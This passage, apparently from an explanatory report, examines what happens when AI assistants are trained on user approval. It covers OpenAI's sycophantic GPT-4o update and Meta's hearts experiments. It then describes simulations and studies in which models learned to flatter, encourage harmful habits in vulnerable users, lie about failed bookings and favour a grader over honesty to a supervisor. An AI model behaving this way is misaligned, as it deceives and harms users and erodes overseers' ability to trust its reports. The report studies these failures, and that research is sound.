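Sharma and colleagues separately tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited this kind of distortion, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers were about as likely to distort as the average one. So the reward model's choices didn't show the strong preference for distortion that the thumbs suggest, but using it didn't do much to prevent distortion either.

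### When everyone has to rate

An experiment can supply the comparison that Anthropic's data lack by randomly giving people a flattering or a frank answer and asking everyone to rate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

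Their preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a section of Reddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes in which the readers had blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o hadn't. Each participant read one AI response, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

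| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason fewer people wanted to apologise or make amends.

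The researchers asked everyone for a rating, so the preference for flattery can't be due to a few unusual people choosing to vote. An advantage of 9 per cent is modest, though, and participants scored answers on a seven-point scale, so the experiments don't show how often such a difference would change a thumbs rating. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. In the second experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right.

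People who vote on a stranger's quarrel on Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole have nothing at stake in it, and they're often willing to tell the poster that they behaved badly. When the poster takes the same quarrel to a chatbot, the only person who can rate the answer is the one it might criticise. Thumbs are therefore an especially poor way to judge personal advice, even when every user is honest.

### What users know that models don't

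Only users know what they meant by a question and whether the answer solved their problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that researchers have undervalued this knowledge because they test it badly.

Two language models tried to improve 1,000 chatbot answers that users had complained about in real conversations. Each model tried once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53 per cent with the complaint and 26 per cent without.

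A still stronger model then compared the two versions without seeing the complaint. Sometimes only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem the user raised. In those cases, the judge preferred that version 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

Unsurprisingly, a model does better at meeting a complaint when it sees the complaint. It was also hard to tell whether a real problem had been solved, and the software's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. A cleaner test used 2,000 answers in which the researchers had planted an error. In that test, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78, and the software's verdicts agreed much better with human checks.

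The paper makes a good case for written feedback, but much of that case doesn't apply to thumbs. A model can learn what to fix from a comment like "You've swapped cause and effect," while a thumbs-down shows only that someone was unhappy. The researchers also had to discard about half of the real complaints because each reflected one person's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A thumbs-down from that person would look the same as one from somebody who had found a mistake in the recipe.

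Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations to study what people wrote after an answer. Training a model on the content of users' complaints improved its results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests. The simpler approach of promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones could make a model worse.

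Part of the disagreement is about who should judge. A strong model rewrote answers using users' complaints, and Liu's team had a reward model compare the rewrites with answers the same strong model wrote from scratch. In one of the collections, the reward model preferred the rewrites only 19 per cent of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, but 48 per cent when it was. This supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' point that a judge who doesn't know what the user wanted will undervalue an answer that provides it. Even when the reward model was shown the complaint, though, the rewrites did no better than the fresh answers.

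Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests. Some were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to keep complying. Rewarding every praised answer in training would teach a model to comply with such requests.

People's behaviour while they read can also help reveal their preferences. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they asked chatbots about topics they didn't know well. A reward model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker would prefer 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent. People also paid most attention to the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answer at all. People who rate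 a long answer may therefore be judging its opening, much as many Reddit users voted on a headline.

All this suggests that users are better judges of whether an answer met their needs than of whether it was true. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

### The raters drift too

The share of thumbs-ups in Anthropic's sample rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later. Claude got better, which probably explains some of the rise, but the mix of rated conversations also changed. Software made up a smaller share, while the six subjects with the most potential for distortion each made up a larger one.

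Sharma and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. As a model improves, fewer people have a broken program to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of ratings on software and 90 per cent of ratings on personal matters are positive. If software falls from 60 to 30 per cent of all ratings, overall approval rises from 78 to 84 per cent even though no answers have improved.

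The potential for distortion also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain the increase. More raters seemed vulnerable, for instance because they were in distress or isolated. Either different people were using the thumbs, or the same people had become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it went on for months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. The researchers couldn't separate these causes.

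If the raters did change, this was the kind of voter drift that may have helped pictures take over Reddit. Reputation inflation is a less likely explanation for the rising approval, because a thumbs-down on Claude is private and loses no seller any business. The closest thing to herding is the carry-over that Nie and colleagues found, in which a person's ratings follow their own mood from earlier turns.

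The drift may also have a different cause than it did on Reddit, where the voters changed largely because the site attracted new people. The people who rate an assistant can change just because it improves, since each problem it solves removes a reason for somebody to complain. A company that trains on this year's thumbs may therefore be learning from different people, with different needs, than it did last year, even if its users are the same.

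## What happened when companies trained assistants on approval?

OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they used people's approval to train a chatbot that the public was already using. OpenAI's case is much better known, but the company released few numbers about it. Meta's researchers published far more detail about their two projects.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, its default model. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

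According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

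Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. In an invented example, suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward shifts the difference 6 points in favour of flattery, and the other changes shift it 5 points the same way. With either shift alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so training makes frankness more likely. With both, the flattering answer scores one point higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

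In this example, OpenAI could have prevented the problem by dropping either the thumbs reward or the other changes, so we can't sensibly assign a share of the blame to thumbs. The real case is even harder to judge, because OpenAI gives no weights in its post and calls its account an early assessment. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

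### Good numbers and a bad feeling

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, and a version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

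A team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. OpenAI's post says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests.

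OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that new versions had to pass, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The test was missing even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed this out to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI chose good test results over the unease of a few experienced people, and a week later called that "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

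People liked HH in the A/B test but complained about it after its release, perhaps because the praise became tiresome after a few days. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, and praise for one's own idea can seem deserved. Once users compared answers on X and Reddit, they could see that ChatGPT praised everybody. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Most people may have gone on liking HH all weekend, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI's post doesn't give the thumbs figures for those days.

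### What came out later

Later reporting gives users' approval a larger role than did OpenAI's post, which listed a combination of causes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that they had weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily in training. That conclusion isn't specific to thumbs feedback. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima says that OpenAI had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

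A further reason to doubt that thumbs alone were responsible is that the version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. Staff called this version GG, and it dated from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted at the time that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward only in the April update. If so, that reward can't explain the flattery in March. The side-by-side choices are a plausible cause, since people can prefer flattery when comparing responses, just as they can when rating one. Replacing thumbs with comparisons might therefore do little to reduce flattery if the same users are judging their own conversations.

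HH was also the default for only about four days, so it probably caused little of the harm that people have since blamed on GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which went on for weeks or months.

American states have since raised sycophancy in legal actions against OpenAI. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for its records on sycophancy and user retention, among other things. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed that month, calls sycophancy a "design feature". Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement.

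These are allegations, and HH could have become flattering without anyone intending it. If flattery brings both thumbs-ups and return visits, a company that selects for them can get a flattering model by accident. That excuse is weaker once the company's own testers have objected. The subpoenaed records might eventually show how much weight OpenAI gave to thumbs feedback.

OpenAI promised to let personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, might let volunteers try some versions early, and would announce even subtle updates. These promises address the April mistake, but the commercial pressure behind it remained. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff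 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of thumbs feedback. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment at Meta. They trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to a reward model that predicted hearts. The reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

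| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even a million answers leave a lot of uncertainty. Han and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from less than 1 per cent to about 19 per cent for the middle version, and from 19 to 37 per cent for the version with the highest weight. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may leave several hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Even so, the 28 per cent increase for the version with the highest weight is hard to explain by chance.

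The versions that gained hearts lost helpfulness. The paper gives the losses as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The gap between two scores is more informative. Under the formula Meta used to train its helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 56 per cent of the time. So the version with the highest weight on hearts was only modestly less helpful than the one trained without them.

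Safety also got slightly worse in both versions trained on hearts, though tripling the weight didn't make it worse still. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the hearts model learned to give refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but that barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The strangest result was needless goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version that gave hearts the most weight answered each message with another farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

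But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. They appeared in about two more answers per hundred. If answers with a goodbye were still twice as likely to get a heart, the added goodbyes account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points.

Most of the increase must have come from something else, most likely tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It's much harder to tell when an assistant has become too encouraging to somebody with a troubled marriage than to count needless "byes".

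### What a correlation of 0.95 can't show

The 0.95 correlation between the hearts model's scores and changes in the live heart rate came from assistant versions that hadn't been trained for hearts, so the three-way test is a useful further check. The model's average score rose by about 18 per cent for the version with a weight of 0.1 and 33 per cent for the version with a weight of 0.3, while the live heart rate rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent. The model may have overestimated the gains, but it ranked the three versions correctly.

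The correlation shows that Meta can predict hearts, but not whether more hearts mean a better assistant. If Meta had chosen among the three versions by this score alone, it would have picked the least helpful one, which also kept saying goodbye. The prediction would have been correct, since that version did get the most hearts. Similarly, software that perfectly predicted Reddit's votes in 2012 would have recommended pictures.

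Han and colleagues base a separate argument for hearts as a target on whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. A similar increase in thumbs-ups went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 per cent lower odds. The analysis allowed for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who like a chatbot will tend both to praise it and to come back. The result therefore doesn't show that training a model to earn more hearts will make anyone stay. Users may also come back without benefiting, as HH's popularity in its A/B test suggests.

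The researchers call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction and would use the score only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those checks are essential because the researchers found that the hearts model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which gained fewer hearts but lost much less helpfulness.

### The version that scored too well

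With Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues were instead trying to increase engagement. They measured breadth, which was roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which was how much people used them if they used them at all. Their results can show whether people chatted more, but not whether they benefited from it.

Before releasing a version, the team had reward models compare its answers with the previous version's answers to the same prompts. A win rate of 50 per cent meant no improvement. Successful versions usually won between 50 and 65 per cent of the time on prompts from user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent on those prompts but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from Meta's internal testing, so by the second measure it was worse than its predecessor.

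When real users tried version 12, depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth rose by 0.05 per cent. The previous version had increased depth by 18.2 per cent and breadth by 4.47 per cent. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited collection of answers, and its scores are reliable only for fairly similar answers. Training had pushed version 12 towards answers that scored highly but were too different from that collection for the scores to be reliable.

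One visible symptom was emojis, which became much more common in versions 11 and 12. The team changed its instructions to annotators and the mix of training data, and the number of emojis came back down. Rising engagement can hide such habits. Version 11 was one of the most successful releases, and people were chatting more while emojis increased. The emojis became an obvious problem only when version 12 failed.

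The team then decided that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and that a large gap between win rates on user traffic and internal prompts should count as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 kept to these rules and engagement rose again. That's encouraging, but Meta chose the limit after one failure in eight public releases, so there is little evidence for the exact figure, and a different product or reward model might need another. The gap between the two win rates seems more useful, since a real improvement ought to show up on both sets of prompts.

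It isn't clear how much thumbs data contributed to version 12. Nie and colleagues cite version 12's failure, along with the biases in their thumbs data, as a reason for keeping predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning. This suggests that version 12's training used such predictions, but the researchers never say so. The suspicious win rates came from the models of annotators' preferences, so version 12 is better evidence of what happens when a company trains too hard against any reward model than of a problem specific to thumbs.

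Meta could recognise version 12 as a failure because people chatted less. But HH's users came back more often, so a company that judged it by Meta's engagement measures would probably have called it a success.

### Faster than Reddit, and harder to see

Reddit shifted towards pictures over five years partly because people posted more of them. With the assistants, users still chose the subjects, but the answers became warmer and more likely to include praise or a goodbye. A reader can enjoy a warm tone at a glance, much like a picture, while checking whether advice is sound takes work.

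The change was also far quicker than Reddit's. Each of Meta's training runs for hearts took one or two days on 256 processors, and OpenAI released HH to all of ChatGPT's users in two days.

Assistants can also pick up habits by imitation, much as writers copy what they see on the front page. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before their reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward the assistant for using them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant was copying earlier turns in its training conversations, which already contained emojis. Once a habit has spread through a company's stored conversations, removing the reward for it may not be enough to stop it.

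Voters on a rating site judge what is in front of them today, but reward models can't keep up with such changes unless the company retrains them. Meta trained one on data up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 61 per cent of pairs from live chats in that month's batch, but on only 50 per cent in a November batch, which is no better than chance. Meta had kept its instructions to annotators much the same, so the conversations had probably changed more than the standards.

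The cases also differ in who could notice the problem. Anyone could look at Reddit's front page, and researchers later counted the pictures from public records. ChatGPT's conversations were private, so the public saw HH's flattery only because it was extreme enough for people to post examples. The public had been using GG for about a month, and its milder sycophancy took longer to become a scandal. At Meta, even the version most strongly optimized for hearts wrote "bye" in fewer than 3 answers out of 100. An ordinary user would have had little reason to suspect a trend, but the company's researchers could count how often each version used the word.

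A company can undo a bad update much faster than a site can change its crowd, and OpenAI removed HH within a day or so of deciding to. GPT-4o itself was harder to withdraw because some users had become attached to its manner. OpenAI tried to withdraw it in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after a strong backlash. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them had asked for more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, many of them to keep it.

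## Can a model learn to manipulate the people who rate it?

Everyone who opens a Reddit post reads the same words, so a writer could adapt to a community but not to each voter. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, who may have revealed a lot about themselves in the conversation. Training on thumbs feedback could therefore teach a model to give each kind of person the answers they tend to rate highly, including bad advice, which some people reward.

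Most of the evidence that this can happen comes from simulations, in which one language model plays the users who rate another.

### Four simulated settings

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues were the first to demonstrate that a model can learn to manipulate its raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It answered messages from simulated users, played by a second model that also scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model.

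| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after doing something risky | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

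In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to buy more. The trained model called her plan "clever" and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. In the bookings setting, the booking software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to lie about the result, ask for more details as if it hadn't tried to book yet, or ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

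The original model had behaved well in these settings, apart from some of its advice and a habit of agreeing with users about politics. Harmful answers became common within a few rounds. The method could only reinforce answers the model happened to write, so small, chance steps towards what the users liked were enough to undo much of its safety training. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

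### Two users in a hundred

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. Many people with an addiction would rate someone higher for telling them a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Most gave sensible feedback and had profiles describing them as independent. The rest rewarded encouragement and had profiles describing them as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. The model received these profiles as notes from earlier conversations.

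Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. When shown two nearly identical messages from a user, with only the character traits in the notes changed, it gave opposite advice.

To see why training favours manipulation, suppose 980 of 1,000 users rate frank advice 8 points and encouragement 3, while the other 20 rate frank advice 4 and encouragement 9.

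| Invented example | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 3.12 |
| Frank with 980, encouraging with 20 | 8.02 |

A model that flattered everyone would get poor ratings, so training on those ratings would discourage flattering everyone. The model gets the highest average rating by flattering only the 20. A company that watched the average would see it rise by a tenth of a point, which looks like a small improvement.

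The word "gullible" in a profile is a strong hint, and the researchers also tested weaker ones. In one test the profiles differed only in favourite colour. Users who liked red rewarded encouragement and users who liked blue didn't, and the model learned to use colour even faster than it had gullibility. In another test there were no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. Half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, which made the pattern much easier to find than it would be at 2 per cent. Still, a model evidently needs only a clue that correlates with how people rate, even if it doesn't understand why they are vulnerable.

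### Why the usual tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy on their models. One measures whether a model answering quiz questions gives in when the user suggests a wrong answer with a remark such as "I think the answer is". The other measures whether a model's comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths are more favourable when the user claims to like it. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users showed no difference from it.

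Those tests measure how a model treats an average user with an ordinary question, so they are likely to miss a model that misbehaves only when someone who sounds dependent on it brings up a bad habit. The harmful behaviour did spread beyond the exact training situations, though. The model trained on advice also lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to that setting.

A better check is to read the conversations used in training, since they contain the clues the model has learned. The researchers' language-model judges could spot the crude encouragement in the therapy setting but often missed subtler steering about bookings and risky choices. Some attempts to filter manipulative conversations out of training led to subtler manipulation.

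The researchers also asked one of the therapy models to write out its reasoning before it answered. For vulnerable users, this reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In rare cases, it described an aim of exploiting the user. This is weak evidence that the model had a plan, because the prompt included repeated requests for its motives, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produces its answer. The evidence that its advice changed is much stronger.

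### How realistic are the raters?

No real person rated any of these conversations. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including booking software that always fails and risky choices that always turn out pleasantly. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. That requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad answers, which they think is plausible because people like to have their views confirmed, can't see everything a chatbot does, and rate answers before the consequences arrive. They add that repeatedly releasing such a model to real users would be expensive and could be unethical. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters. Those raters were outsiders the model knew nothing about, so they should have been harder to manipulate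 than a chatbot's own users.

The 2 per cent result answers the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but not the objection that real ratings are much rarer and messier. The simulation in effect attached a thumb to one conversation in eight, and each thumb reliably reflected the user's type. Google's programmers rated 0.6 per cent of turns. At that rate, a million answers would bring only about 120 ratings from a vulnerable 2 per cent of users, and some of those would reflect something other than the user's type. A widely used assistant gives far more than a million answers, so the pattern might still be strong enough to learn, but we can't tell from this experiment.

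Simulated users also differ from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers in a test of customer-service software. The models were too co-operative, seldom objected to the software's mistakes, and rated conversations more favourably than people did. Extra generosity wouldn't by itself distort the therapy experiment, because it compares conversations and picks the best and worst. It would matter if the simulated users were more generous to some kinds of answer than to others.

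Simulated raters can also err in the other direction. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent objected after a challenge and 8.2 per cent after an endorsement. A GPT model playing the same users objected 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases, mostly depending on whether it judged the chatbot to be right. Such simulated raters might reward flattery less than real people do. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted more like the real users, so Huang recommends checking each simulator separately. Neither study tested the prompts that Williams and colleagues used, so we don't know which way their raters erred.

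### Thanks for trying

In the bookings setting, the user was pleased because the model had lied. But a user who hasn't been deceived may also thank an assistant for failed work, to be polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough that they might run on a phone. Each did 30 tasks a day and was retrained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp ran 127 of these experiments, some lasting a simulated year.

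Most of the experiments took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on a separate set of tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain.

Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that saw the user's request and reaction but not the purchase. In one design, this judge scored only how satisfied the user sounded. The simulated users reacted somewhat like real ones, with a mix of thanks, complaints, vague replies and polite ways of giving up. Two of the five runs did nearly as well as runs that used the true outcome. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night and never recovered.

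Each of the three models had learned that night from one to three attempts in which it politely gave up. In one, a shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction its top score. A model in this shop mainly had to learn to complete a purchase rather than keep browsing, so a few rewarded failures taught it not to buy.

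A redesigned judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Having only about two lessons a day may have contributed, but Kongsilp couldn't establish the cause.

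These judges interpreted what users wrote. A thumbs-up needs no interpretation, and its closest counterpart in the study was a judge that was given the exact verdict the user meant to give. Users in that test praised only correct purchases, so the judge never accepted a failure. It accepted at most seven attempts in two weeks, yet three of five runs reached 54 or more. The other two stayed near where they started. So a few honest ratings from people who can see the result can be quite valuable, at least for a skill this simple.

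### What the customer couldn't see

Kongsilp then tried the improved judge on a customer-service test with simulated airline and shop customers. Success depended on changes to a database that the customers never saw. In about 80 per cent of the conversations the judge accepted, the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. It didn't, but the customer replied that everything was perfect.

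The customers meant their thanks, so the judge hadn't misread anyone. In an invented example, a model completes 20 of 100 requests but tells all 100 customers that it's done. Nine in ten customers thank it, whether or not it completed their request. That gives 18 thanks for successes and 72 for failures, so 80 per cent of the thanks are for failures, the same as the failure rate among all the requests. The thanks therefore contain no information about which requests succeeded. A judge that was better at reading tone, or even minds, would get the same result, because the customers themselves don't know whether their requests were completed.

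If a model admits some of its failures, training on ratings can make it less honest. Customers are less likely to thank it for a failure it admits, so training on thanks favours the failures it conceals. The bookings model learned to lie this way. Correct behaviour can also lower approval. Before any training, Kongsilp's judge detected approval after 30 per cent of failed airline tasks but only 6 per cent of successful ones. Kongsilp notes that refusing was the right answer to some airline requests, and customers probably don't thank anyone for a refusal.

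After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model's overall success rate had fallen from 23 to 4 per cent. It also fell, from 23 to 13 per cent, when the judge knew the true outcome, apparently because most of the lessons came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other work. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the runs with true outcomes ended at 35 per cent and the runs with customers' reactions averaged 2 per cent.

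Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Kongsilp warns that this is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because the models all started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

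A large company's assistant is unlikely to collapse like this overnight. These models learned from zero to six attempts on the first night, so one mistaken lesson could be most of their training, while a company would pool many thousands of ratings. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the simulated customers may also have been too easily pleased. But if people generally thank an assistant for work they can't check, hidden failures will make up a similar share of a million ratings as of a hundred. Real users often can't check the work, for instance when an assistant says it has read a long document or fixed a program.

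### Siding with the grader

A model could form an idea of who is grading it and what the grader wants. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves like one that tries to help users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. Researchers from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic code grader preferred single quotation marks in programs while users preferred double ones, and the other learned the opposite. Both kinds work equally well, so the researchers could tell from each copy's choice whose preference it followed.

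The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a real training run. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less across versions when the conflict was between two other parties.

The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

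This evidence comes from a company's own training rather than a toy model, but it doesn't cover a released product. The saved versions of the model had no safety training and all came from one run. The grader was software that checks code, and it took precedence over users, among others. The study therefore doesn't show that a model trained on thumbs would start to pursue them. A code grader scores every attempt, while thumbs are rare and usually reach the model through a reward model. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, though they suggest a chat model might be most sensitive to what earns rewards in conversation.

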